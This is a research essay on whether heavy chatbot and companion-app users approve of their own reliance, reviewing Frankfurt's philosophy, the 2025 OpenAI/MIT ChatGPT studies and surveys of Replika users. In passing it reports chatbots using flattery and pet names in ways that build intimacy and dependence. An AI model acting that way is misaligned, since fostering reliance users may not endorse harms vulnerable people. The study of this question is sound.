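# Do heavy users of chatbots and companion apps endorse their own reliance?

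## What would it mean for users to endorse their own reliance?

Some people talk to chatbots for hours at a stretch and come to depend on them for company, comfort or help. Some of these chatbots are companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, which people use mainly for friendship, romance, role-play or company. Others are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which their makers sell for many tasks, though plenty of people also talk to them about their private lives. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) cites polling that found 27 percent of Americans use chatbots, including ChatGPT, for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection.

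Users endorse their reliance on a chatbot if they approve of it. Reliance here means regularly turning to a chatbot for help, comfort or company, and the term implies no judgment about whether that is good or bad. Researchers have measured how attached and satisfied heavy users are, and how upset they become when a service changes. None of these is the same as approval, and researchers have seldom asked users directly whether they approve of their reliance.

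### Six kinds of answer

Joan, an invented user, is 52 and talks to a companion app for about three hours most evenings. She enjoys it, and says it helps her sleep and got her through a bad winter. She was miserable when the service went down for a weekend. She tells friends, without much embarrassment, that she is dependent on it.

None of this settles whether Joan approves of her reliance. She may be glad to have found a dependable source of comfort at 52 and want to keep using it as she does now. Or she may wish she were someone who rang her sister in the evenings instead. In either case, she would give the same answers to most of the questions that researchers ask.

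| Kind of answer | A question that would draw it out | Joan's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Do you like talking to it? | Yes |
| Perceived benefit | Has it helped you? | Yes, with sleep and with the winter |
| Distress at loss | How would you feel if it were gone tomorrow? | Miserable |
| Self-described dependence | Are you dependent on it? | Yes |
| Judgment that use is excessive or should change | Do you use it too much, or in a way you would like to change? | Unknown |
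| Approval after reflection | Now that you have thought it over with the relevant facts in view, do you want to go on relying on it as you do? | Unknown |

Most studies measure enjoyment, perceived benefit, distress at loss or self-described dependence. Real cases show why these measures don't reliably indicate whether users approve of their reliance.

Perceived benefit looks most like endorsement. Jones (2026), in *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*, reports on Chris Smith, a trucking manager from Oklahoma who has a ChatGPT companion called Sol. Smith credits its advice and encouragement with helping him eat better, pay off debt and be a better partner to his girlfriend. "It really has improved every single part of my life," he said. Smith is describing effects. Most people would take his words as approval, and they may be, but he could say all of this and still wish he had not needed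 a chatbot to get there. He has also changed how he relies on Sol, and no longer takes it on dates through his phone, but judging by what he said, he has not rejected that reliance.

Distress at losing a chatbot is even weaker evidence for or against endorsement. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed unsolicited Reddit posts from before and after updates that changed Replika and ChatGPT, and found users who described their chatbot as "gone" or as "someone else". Their grief is good evidence that the attachment was strong. It doesn't show whether they thought the attachment was good to have, because people also grieve for marriages they were right to leave. It also doesn't show that something was wrong with the attachment. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can give people a sense of security. The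 risk he saw was that it leaves users exposed to whatever the company does next.

Continued use is a doubtful sign of endorsement, because people may keep using a chatbot even if they disapprove of their reliance on it. *You're in relationship with AI*, an opinion column by Olson, describes an early 2025 interview by Amelia Miller, who now works as a "Human-AI Relationship Coach". Miller spoke to a woman who had been in a relationship with ChatGPT for more than 18 months and sometimes found it forgetful and generic. When Miller asked why she did not just stop, the woman said that she had come too far to "delete him" and that it was too late. Olson interprets this as helplessness, but it could also be loyalty, since people say much the same, fondly, about long marriages. Her answer explains why she stayed, but we can't tell from it whether she was glad she had.

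Asking users whether they use a chatbot too much comes closer to asking whether they endorse their reliance, but it covers only part of that question. A user who says yes may object only to the amount. Joan, for example, may think three hours is too long but be happy with about one. A user who says no may still not approve of the reliance, since someone might spend only twenty minutes a day, see nothing excessive in that, and dislike confiding in software at all.

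### Frankfurt's distinction

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of the difference between the two Joans in a 1971 paper, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". In his terms, wanting a drink, a cigarette or an evening with an app is a first-order desire. People can also have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. For example, a smoker who wants a cigarette may also want to be free of that desire.

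Frankfurt then imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving, so as to understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor wants to have the desire but does not want it to move him to act. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to move one to act. This is the notion that matters for reliance, so the question about Joan is whether she wants her desire for the app's company to decide how she spends her evenings.

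His best-known examples are two addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it without success. The willing addict is pleased with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. Both have the same craving and take the drug, and both would truthfully call themselves addicted if asked. Describing oneself as dependent therefore doesn't show whether one endorses the dependence.

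Frankfurt's third figure is the wanton, who acts on whichever desire is strongest and has no view about which desire should guide their actions. Some heavy chatbot users are probably in a milder version of this position, because nothing has prompted them to form a view about their reliance. If a researcher asks whether they approve of it, they will most likely answer, but they may form that view only when asked.

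Approval after reflection, or reflective endorsement, asks for more than Frankfurt did. He allowed that people may form their second-order volitions carelessly. Reflective endorsement is the approval that a user gives, or would give, after thinking the reliance over with the relevant facts in view, and the facts can make a difference. Olson writes that many of the people Miller spoke to did not know about the techniques, frequent flattery among them, by which chatbots create a feeling of intimacy. One of Miller's clients spent a long commute talking to ChatGPT by voice. She suggested that he list people he could ring instead, and he did not think anyone would want to hear from him. She asked how he would feel if they rang him, and he admitted that he would feel good. Suppose he had approved of his commuting habit up to then. His approval would have rested partly on a belief about his friends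 that he had just found a reason to doubt. (Approval can also bend to fit a life with few alternatives, which is a difficulty for any self-report.)

The words "or would give" are the main reason that definition is hard to study. A survey can record the approval people do give, but researchers can only predict what people would say after an hour's thought and with more facts, unless they give participants that time and information.

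### Scores and statements

Studies also differ in how they establish that someone is dependent. Some use self-described dependence, which means the user says she is dependent. Others, such as the MIT Media Lab's 2025 trial, use a dependence score, which researchers compute from a questionnaire about needing the chatbot and being distressed without it. The two can disagree. One user might call herself dependent, meaning only that she uses the app every day, and score in the middle of the scale. Another might dislike the word but score near the top.

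Neither measure shows whether users approve of their own reliance. Questionnaires on problematic use, which involves preoccupation, loss of control or harm to the rest of life, come somewhat closer because an item on failed attempts to cut down can show that a user wants to change. But researchers choose the items and decide what total counts as a problem, so a high score reflects their classification of the user, who may not agree with it.

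### Why the question became practical

At least one AI company uses the user's own considered approval as the test of acceptable reliance on its chatbot. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. It says that Claude should not foster excessive reliance on itself where this is not in a person's genuine interest, and that acceptable forms of reliance are those a person "would endorse on reflection".

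The constitution's first example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may have no wish to learn how to write it. That person can keep relying on Claude for code without any conflict. It is different if they have said that they want to get better at programming, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is not in their interest. In the case closest to Joan's, a person relies on Claude for emotional support, and Claude can give it "while showing that it cares about the person having other beneficial sources of support". Anthropic compares this to a trusted friend, to whom people return because the friend adds something of value to their lives, not because they feel a compulsion. Frankfurt's unwilling addict does feel a compulsion, so his reliance would not meet this standard.

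This passage uses two tests: whether the person would endorse the reliance, and whether it is in their interest. The two usually agree, but a user could, on reflection, endorse reliance that harms her. Studies of well-being provide evidence about her interest, but researchers would have to ask whether she approves of her reliance to learn whether she would endorse it.

OpenAI treats emotional reliance as a potential harm. In October 2025 it added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to "isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant", even when a person sees the assistant as a kind of companion. The section's examples deal with emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness.

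OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" as the name of a hazard, so the term is narrower than reliance in the neutral sense. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that clinicians helped the company define unhealthy attachment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists "unhealthy emotional attachment to the model" alongside psychosis, mania and thoughts of suicide. A clinician could judge whether an attachment is unhealthy in this sense without asking the user if she approves of it. OpenAI makes a related distinction about time in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, where it says it intends to optimise for the user's benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site". This implies that some long hours are beneficial, but leaves open who decides which.

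OpenAI's more recent Model Spec discusses reflection in general terms. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 that the company had reorganised the Spec around five values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage on users who might, "on reflection", regret something they asked for, such as sending an angry email. The model may raise this possibility and help the user think, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

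That warning is about requests in general, but it also applies to anyone who uses a "would endorse on reflection" test for Joan. They have to estimate her answer, and they can do that better with evidence about what people in her position say when asked and how often they change their minds.

### Loneliness and heavy use

Loneliness is the painful sense that one's relationships are fewer or less close than one wants. Being alone is a circumstance, and people often experience one without the other. Someone who lives alone may not feel lonely, while a married man who works in a busy office may feel lonely every day. Researchers usually measure loneliness by questionnaire. Some also count social contacts, but findings about contacts and findings about loneliness should not be treated as interchangeable.

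Heavy use means use near the top of a study's own range, and that range differs greatly between studies. Someone who chats for half an hour a day could be among the heaviest users in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT account holders, most of whom use it only for brief tasks. The same person would be a light user in a survey of Replika subscribers who talk to an AI partner every night. Two studies of "heavy users" can therefore describe groups that barely overlap, so each result needs to be reported with the threshold used.

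Where researchers find heavy users can also affect how much endorsement they observe. People choose to post on a chatbot's forum, and Harvard Gazette notes that those who do are more likely to be power users and do not necessarily represent the wider population. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the people sampled differ from the population the study is about. It could make endorsement look more or less common than it is, because a fan forum will tend to attract users who are content with their reliance, while a forum for people trying to quit will attract those who are not.

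## What did the 2025 OpenAI and MIT studies learn from heavy ChatGPT users?

OpenAI can identify heavy ChatGPT users by counting the messages each account sends. In March 2025, it and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of emotional conversations with ChatGPT. For one study, OpenAI surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran automated checks on millions of real conversations. For the other, the two teams paid nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The studies show a good deal about how heavy users feel about ChatGPT and how they score on questionnaires about dependence. But neither team asked users whether they approved of relying on ChatGPT or wanted to rely on it less.

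### How OpenAI picked its power users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the work on real accounts. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk aloud with ChatGPT in real time, because they expected live speech to draw out more emotion than typing.

Starting in the last quarter of 2024, OpenAI ranked users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode each day by how many messages they had sent in it. Anyone who reached the top 1,000 on a given day counted as a "power user" until the study ended, even if they hardly used the feature again. OpenAI compared them with "control users", a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode.

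Heavy use here therefore means a high rank on at least one day, with no minimum number of minutes or weeks. Someone who practised Spanish aloud for one whole Saturday could qualify, as could someone who talked to ChatGPT about her divorce every night. Only 1,000 users could make the list on any one day, while more than 400 million people used ChatGPT each week by February 2025. The list also excluded anyone who never used the voice feature, even someone who typed to ChatGPT for four hours a night.

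Phang and colleagues point out that OpenAI began following power users only after their use was already high, which may bias the later results. People who enter a study on a day of unusually heavy use will tend to use ChatGPT less afterward, whatever they think of it.

### The eleven survey questions

In mid-November 2024 OpenAI showed both groups a pop-up on the ChatGPT website inviting them to take a short survey. It received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from power users and 2,333 from control users. Ten of the eleven questions were statements that people rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The last was whether using ChatGPT had decreased, increased or not changed their desire to interact with other people. OpenAI mainly wanted to know whether people saw ChatGPT more as a tool or as a companion.

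Eight of the questions fit the six kinds of answer that Joan, the invented user, might give about her app.

| Kind of answer | What OpenAI asked users |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Whether they enjoy casual conversations with ChatGPT; whether they find it more comfortable than talking face to face |
| Perceived benefit | Whether they can rely on it for useful or knowledge-seeking tasks; whether it has supported them in difficult emotional situations; whether they can tell it things they don't feel comfortable telling other people |
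| Distress at loss | Whether they would be upset if they lost access for a time, if its voice changed significantly, or if its "personality" did |
| Self-described dependence | Nothing |
| Judgment that use is excessive or should change | Nothing |
| Approval after reflection | Nothing |

The other three questions covered users' beliefs about ChatGPT and its effect on them: whether it displays human-like sensitivity, whether they consider it a friend, and how it has affected their desire for other people's company.

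Some of these placements are debatable. People who find ChatGPT more comfortable than face-to-face conversation might be pleased or embarrassed by that, and a shy person could agree with the statement while wishing it were false. The statement about relying on ChatGPT for tasks is about whether ChatGPT is dependable, which people could also say of a dictionary, though it is easy to mistake for a statement about the user's dependence.

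The question about wanting other people's company came closest to asking about something a user might regret. A user who answered that her desire to see people had decreased might be alarmed, or she might be relieved because she used to go out from a sense of duty. OpenAI could have learned which by asking whether she was glad of the change.

### What power users answered

OpenAI converted the ten ratings to numbers from -2 to 2 and compared the averages. The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to say ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations and to expect distress if its voice or personality changed. They were also slightly more likely to call it a friend and to find it more comfortable than face-to-face conversation. Phang and colleagues say a minority in both groups held either of those two views, but give the exact shares only in charts.

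Control users gave slightly higher ratings than power users on casual conversation and knowledge-seeking tasks, so the people who had talked to ChatGPT most did not report enjoying casual conversation with it more than other voice users did. Many power users may have had practical reasons for their heavy use, such as language practice or dictation. Some may also have come to use it more than their enjoyment would explain. We can't tell these explanations apart from the survey, but the result is a good reason not to treat hours of use as a measure of liking, let alone approval.

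The small differences are hard to interpret. Both groups already used Advanced Voice Mode, so a comparison with people who only typed might have shown a larger gap. Someone could also have counted as a power user because of one busy day, which would dilute the answers of those who talked to ChatGPT every night.

Selection bias could push the results either way. Only people who chose to click on the pop-up took part, and Phang and colleagues give no response rate. People who are fond of ChatGPT may have been more likely to respond than people who were uneasy about their use, or less likely. OpenAI could also show the pop-up only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode at first ran only on mobile devices. The survey therefore missed people who spoke to ChatGPT on their phones and never opened it on a computer, whose opinions of their own reliance would be especially useful.

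To answer the three questions about being upset, users also had to predict a feeling. Such predictions can come true, as the grief in the Reddit posts De Freitas analysed shows, but people often misjudge how long the feeling will last.

### Automated labels for conversations

OpenAI's researchers also wanted evidence that didn't depend on what users said about themselves, so they wrote 25 automated classifiers, called EmoClassifiersV1. Each one prompts a language model to label a conversation yes, no or unsure on a question such as whether the user is seeking emotional support. No human read the conversations from real accounts.

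The classifiers work in two stages:

1. Five broad classifiers look for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and dependence on ChatGPT for emotional support.
2. Twenty narrower classifiers look for particular behaviour, such as a user sharing personal problems or ChatGPT using a pet name. OpenAI runs a narrow classifier only if one of the broad ones linked to it has already returned a yes, which saves a great deal of computing on conversations about spreadsheets.

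OpenAI then calculated the share of each user's conversations that received each label. Power users had higher rates than control users on every label, and more than double the rate on some, including the one for pet names. Three of the labels with large gaps, for pet names, demands on the user and expressions of desire, describe ChatGPT's side of the conversation. They may reflect roles users had asked it to play, but they are not direct evidence of what users felt.

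Phang and colleagues examined about 6,000 power users who held more than 80 percent of their conversations in English. The typical user triggered most of the labels in around 1 percent of conversations or less. The labels appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and for a small number of people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. This agrees with the main claim of OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), that emotional use is rare and concentrated in a small group even among heavy users. The people whose endorsement is most in question are therefore a minority of OpenAI's power users, and the averages from its survey mostly describe other people.

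Over time, the labels usually became less frequent or stayed about level. This analysis covered power users with at least 14 separate days of use, roughly the more active half of the group. For a few of them, the share of emotional conversations rose. Phang and colleagues could not say whether ChatGPT had encouraged this or whether it came from something else in those users' lives.

The researchers could compare survey answers with conversation labels for around 400 users who had completed the survey and passed the test for English. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend tended to trigger the five broad labels more often. They also expressed affection, attributed human qualities to ChatGPT and sought support in a larger share of their conversations. This suggests that calling ChatGPT a friend in the survey reflected a difference in how people treated it.

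However, the agreement comes partly from how OpenAI measured affectionate language. One of the example phrases it gave its classifier is "You're a great friend." A person who says this to ChatGPT will be more likely to tick "agree" when a survey asks if it is a friend. The estimates for the warmest users are also based on few people, since only about 400 were spread over five possible answers.

One of the narrow classifiers, "Fear of Addiction", checks whether a user expresses such a fear to ChatGPT. It bears on endorsement more directly than any survey question did, because a user who expresses this fear is at least uneasy about her reliance. OpenAI plotted the results for this label alongside the others but did not discuss them separately. A low rate would prove little anyway, because people who worry about talking to ChatGPT too much have an obvious reason to raise it with someone else.

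### Why reports give different numbers of conversations

Accounts of this study give its size as anywhere from 3 million to 40 million. In the full paper, Phang and colleagues report roughly 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations. That is about 12 per conversation, which is plausible because the system has 25 classifiers and skips many of them.

In the abstract on the MIT Media Lab's website, Phang and colleagues give "over 4 million conversations" instead. The wording is otherwise almost identical, so the two figures probably come from different drafts. OpenAI's summary mentions "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which looks like a rounded count of classifications. The Decoder's news report, *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds*, described these as nearly 40 million conversations, about ten times too many.

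It is safest to describe the study as covering more than 3 million conversations. A preliminary comparison of text and voice used a separate set of 398,707 conversations. These are counts of conversations, not people, and the part of the study that connects conversations with users' opinions includes only about 400 users.

### The four-week experiment

An observational study like this can't show how ChatGPT affects people, so OpenAI and MIT also ran a randomized controlled trial, an experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions of a treatment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports it in detail.

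The researchers recruited 2,539 adults through CloudResearch, an online service for finding study participants, and offered them $100 for completing the study. Each participant received a new ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, with no upper limit. Of the recruits, 981 (39 percent) met the requirements, which included filling in all the weekly questionnaires and holding at least ten conversations in the assigned mode.

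Chance assigned each person to one of three modes:

- text only
- a neutral voice, which the researchers had instructed to be formal and efficient and to keep emotions in check
- an engaging voice, which they had instructed to be spirited, to express feelings openly and to reflect the user's emotions

Each participant also got one of three daily tasks at random. Some had personal conversations from a list of prompts, such as one about a treasured memory. Others had non-personal conversations, for example about how to budget. The rest could talk about anything. With the three modes, this made nine groups of about 109 people each.

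These participants were not a sample of people who depend on chatbots. Nearly 70 percent had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before the trial. They used the chatbot daily because the researchers paid them to, and they averaged 5.32 minutes a day, little more than the minimum. The lightest user averaged 1.01 minutes and the heaviest 27.65. Joan's three hours an evening would be more than six times the heaviest user's average.

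These times are estimates. When two messages came within a minute of each other, the researchers counted the gap between them as use, and otherwise they allowed 15 seconds for a message. They checked this method against the actual length of voice conversations and found that it tended to underestimate the totals. It may underestimate text conversations by more, because someone can spend several minutes writing one long message.

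### The four scales

Fang and colleagues measured four outcomes, each with an existing questionnaire, and averaged each person's answers into a score.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8, a short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale | 1 to 4 | Feeling more isolated and short of companionship |
| Socialization | LSNS-6, the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale | 0 to 5 | More contact with, and support from, family and friends |
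| Emotional dependence | ADS-9, the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale | 1 to 5 | More longing, subordination and loss of autonomy in relation to the chatbot |
| Problematic use | PCUS, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1 to 5 | More preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control and use to change one's mood |

Phang and colleagues and the appendix to Fang and colleagues' paper both give the range for problematic use as 1 to 5, but one passage in Fang and colleagues' results gives a different range.

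The socialization scale mostly counts the relatives and friends a person hears from, can confide in or could ask for help, so a fall in the score could be the person's own choice.

The dependence score comes from a questionnaire that psychologists designed for relationships between people. Its criteria include intense longing for a partner, a damaged sense of autonomy, self-deception and negative feelings. Most people would dislike several of these in themselves, so a very high score would be a reason to expect that a user disapproves of their own reliance, though not proof.

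The problematic-use scale mixes answers about loss of control, which help show whether a user wants to change, with answers that a contented user could give. For example, someone who talks to ChatGPT to cheer herself up is using it to change her mood, and she may think that is an excellent use of a chatbot. The average score doesn't show which kind of answer raised it.

Few participants had much dependence to approve or disapprove of. The average starting score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale where the lowest possible score is 1. Someone who chose the lowest answer to five of the nine questions and the second-lowest to the other four would score about that. The researchers took this first measurement at the end of week one, after participants had used their accounts for several days, so it isn't a true baseline.

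### How much more dependent were heavier users?

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the study with worse scores on all four outcomes. Fang and colleagues used regression to relate daily time to final scores, holding constant each person's starting score and other factors. The coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness, -0.05 for socialization, 0.10 for emotional dependence and 0.04 for problematic use.

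Before running the regressions, Fang and colleagues converted daily time into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's times were spread around the average. A coefficient of 0.10 therefore means that someone whose daily time was one standard deviation longer, not one minute longer, scored 0.10 points higher on dependence, other things being equal.

Fang and colleagues don't print the standard deviation itself. Figures in their appendix suggest about 2.7 minutes, if each row there stands for one participant. On that estimate, ten extra minutes a day comes to 10 ÷ 2.7, or about 3.7 standard deviations. For a person who used ChatGPT for about 15 minutes a day instead of 5, the predicted differences would be:

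| Outcome | Calculation | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 3.7 × 0.03 | 0.11 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 4 |
| Socialization | 3.7 × -0.05 | 0.19 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 5 |
| Emotional dependence | 3.7 × 0.10 | 0.37 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Problematic use | 3.7 × 0.04 | 0.15 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 5 |

The difference in socialization is equivalent to moving about one step down on one of the six questions, such as from having three or four friends to call on for help to having two. The difference in dependence is larger, equivalent to about three one-step increases in total across nine questions. It would raise a person's score from the starting average of 1.45 to about 1.8, well below the midpoint of 3. If the coefficients had been per minute, the same ten minutes would have added a full point.

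The calculation assumes that each additional minute matters as much as the last, and few participants used ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day. It certainly shouldn't be extended to three hours. When Phang and colleagues divided the participants into tenths by total time, the heaviest groups showed statistically significant rises in dependence and problematic use and a fall in socialization. So the pattern doesn't depend entirely on fitting a straight line, though each tenth contains only about 98 people.

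The coefficients may also be less precise than they appear. The regression table in the first version of Fang and colleagues' paper lists 981 participants but 4,896 degrees of freedom, a number that reflects how many independent observations were in the analysis. That is exactly 981 times 5, minus 9, which suggests that each participant may have been entered five times. If so, and if the researchers did not correct for this, the results would seem more certain than they are.

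### Did the extra time cause the worse scores?

Participants were randomly assigned a mode and task but chose how long to talk, so those who talked longer may have differed from the others to begin with.

Phang and colleagues found that participants who had less contact with family and friends at the start later tended to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of -0.09). Participants who used it more also tended to lose more contact over the four weeks (-0.217). Time spent using ChatGPT accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in how much participants' social contact changed.

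People with little contact at the start tended to gain a little, while people with plenty tended to lose some, although these two results might suggest that those with little contact would lose the most. Phang and colleagues suggest that this is regression to the mean. Anyone's score depends partly on how that week happens to be going, so people with very low scores will usually score somewhat higher the next time, and those with very high scores somewhat lower.

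Fang and colleagues controlled for starting scores in their regressions, which deals with part of the problem but doesn't account for events during the month. A participant whose boyfriend left him in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more, seen fewer people and felt lonelier, all because of the breakup. Chatbot use and loneliness could also influence each other, as *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports from a 12-month study.

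Every participant also used a chatbot. On average they were less lonely at the end of the four weeks than at the start, and socialized less, but without a group that had no chatbot, we can't tell whether either change would have happened anyway. Phang and colleagues list the lack of such a group among the things they would improve if they ran the experiment again. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers did include one, having people either chat with Replika or play word games. They also tracked whether people carried on afterwards, and predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games. To learn what an extra ten minutes does, however, researchers would have to assign different amounts of time at random.

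More than 60 percent of the people recruited for the OpenAI and MIT trial are missing from its results, which makes it especially hard to judge whether users approve of their reliance. People who found daily conversations with ChatGPT tiresome or disturbing had a good reason to drop out, and the $100 may not have been enough to keep them. Those who stayed were probably more tolerant of the conversations than those who left.

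### The effects of voice and topic

In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that people in both voice modes ended up less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot, with less problematic use, than people who typed, after adjusting for time spent with it. These advantages shrank with longer use, and people with the neutral voice then had less social contact and more problematic use than those who typed. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but with less dependence and problematic use. These differences also shrank with longer use.

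These findings are not very secure. Another table in the same version shows no effect of mode or task. Adjusting for time spent talking is also risky, because the assigned mode may have changed how long people talked. The engaging voice with no set task was the most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users. If researchers compare only people who talked for equal time, they lose the evenly matched groups that random assignment created.

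The team later revised and retitled the paper. The new version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no main effects of mode or task. The researchers instead emphasize that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. Articles from March 2025 that credit voice mode with better well-being describe results that the researchers no longer present in that form.

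In the revised version, worse outcomes are also associated with trust in the chatbot and with social attraction to it, meaning how much a person likes it as company. OpenAI similarly reported in its March 2025 summary that people who saw ChatGPT as a friend that could fit into their personal lives were more likely to experience negative effects, although it warned that the study design could not show why.

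People who trust ChatGPT and think of it as a friend seem likely to approve of relying on it. If so, approval may be most common among the people who end up with the worst scores. But people who feel close to ChatGPT may also have had more reason to worry about relying on it. The researchers already gave these participants a weekly questionnaire, and adding a question about whether they approved of their reliance would have helped settle this.

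## How do Replika users judge their attachment to it?

Few participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial became strongly attached to ChatGPT. Researchers studying strong attachment have more often turned to users of Replika, which Luka launched in 2017. Each user names a character, designs its avatar and can treat it as a friend, mentor or partner. Users who answered researchers' questions mostly credited Replika with some benefit, while people who wrote about mental health on its Reddit forum described harm more often than help. Part of that difference comes from what researchers asked, and the people on the forum wrote without being asked.

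### Harmful or helpful?

Guingrich and Graziano (2023), in *Chatbots as social companions*, came closest to asking Replika users to judge their attachment to it. In January and February 2023, they recruited 82 regular users through Replika's Reddit forum, with no minimum hours of use. For comparison, they used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, to recruit 135 people who did not use companion chatbots.

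The users rated how their relationship with Replika had affected their social interactions, their relationships with family or friends, and their self-esteem, on a scale from 1 ("very harmful") to 7 ("very helpful"). The average was 5.16 for social interactions and 4.84 for family and friends. "Neutral" was the most common answer for both, and most of the other users thought Replika had helped. Nobody rated its effect on their social interactions as "very harmful".

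The non-users read a short description of Replika with pictures of the app, imagined themselves as users and rated how the relationship would affect them. They expected it to be harmful. The users had experience and the non-users were guessing, but that doesn't establish that the non-users were wrong. People whom Replika had harmed were less likely to be on its forum in early 2023, so the users' average may be too positive. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, about 70 percent of the users were men, compared with 42 percent of the non-users.

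Users judged how Replika affected the rest of their lives, so their answers measure perceived benefit rather than approval of their reliance. Participants also rated the idea of depending on the chatbot a lot, alongside hypotheticals such as the chatbot becoming a living being. The item about dependence is closer to endorsement, but Guingrich and Graziano base their main conclusion on the ratings of harm and help.

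They also found that people who thought of the chatbot as more conscious and humanlike tended to see more benefit in it. This matters for whether users would endorse their attachment on reflection, since a user who thinks well of Replika because she believes it has feelings may think less well of it if she stops believing that. But the correlation doesn't show that users reason this way. They could equally have come to see a mind in Replika because they had benefited from it.

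### What students wrote

For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month, and let them answer in their own words. They recruited in late 2021 by emailing people chosen at random from a list of Replika users, and gave each participant a $20 gift card for the 40-to-60-minute survey. This method can reach people who never visit a fan forum, but it misses anyone who quit Replika within a month.

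The survey had 13 open questions about the students' lives, what they believed Replika was, their connection with it and the results of using it. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds of benefit, and a student could report more than one.

| Benefit that students described | Share of the 1,006 |
|---|---|
| A friend or companion who was always available, didn't judge or was good to talk to | 50% |
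| Something like therapy | 18.1% |
| A positive change in how they acted, thought or treated people | 23.6% |
| Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide | 3% |

Altogether, 63.3 percent described at least one of these. The open questions were optional, and the researchers could only count what people chose to write, so the other 36.7 percent did not necessarily say that Replika had not helped.

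The same caution applies to the complaints. Only one student wrote that they felt dependent on Replika for their mental health, two were uncomfortable with its sexual conversations, and five objected that paid upgrades could make its support unaffordable. Maples and colleagues saw no clear pattern of negative outcomes. But they did ask how Replika had affected the students' human relationships. Excluding the group who mentioned suicide, 8 percent of students described Replika as displacing human contact, 23 percent said it had stimulated their relationships with other people, and 69 percent reported neither. The 8 percent is about 78 people, far more than complained of dependence. Some of them may have regretted having less human contact, and others may have welcomed it.

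Thirty students volunteered that Replika had kept them from suicide, and one called it "solely responsible for me not taking my own life". Maples and colleagues describe this in some places as preventing an attempt and in others as halting suicidal thoughts, which is a weaker claim. They compared the thirty with the other 976 participants, but those students used Replika too, so the survey can't show what would have happened to the thirty without it. Still, these reports are as strong as any testimony of benefit in the research on Replika. I expect most of the thirty were glad they had Replika at the time, which gives them a reason to endorse having relied on it then. But that doesn't mean they wanted to keep relying on it.

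On a standard loneliness questionnaire, 90 percent of these students scored as lonely, and 43 percent as severely or very severely lonely. Yet 90 percent also scored medium or high on a questionnaire about how much support they could expect from other people. So we can't assume they valued Replika because they had nobody else, although that may have been true of some.

### How heavy users feel about their chatbots

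*She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, recruited through Prolific, Facebook, Reddit and Discord. All had used the chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. This threshold for heavy use is about 26 minutes a day, which is close to the average of the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial but only a seventh of Joan's use, if she talks to her app every night.

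Manoli and colleagues don't describe asking users whether they approved of their attachment. In the closest measures, users rated how strongly they felt various emotions toward their chatbot, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much").

| Feeling toward the chatbot | Replika users, average | ChatGPT users, average |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 7.79 | 6.74 |
| Shame | 7.22 | 5.64 |
| Love | 6.62 | 2.44 |
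| Uneasiness | 1.69 | 1.92 |
| Respect | 1.42 | 0.91 |
| Fear | 1.00 | 1.90 |

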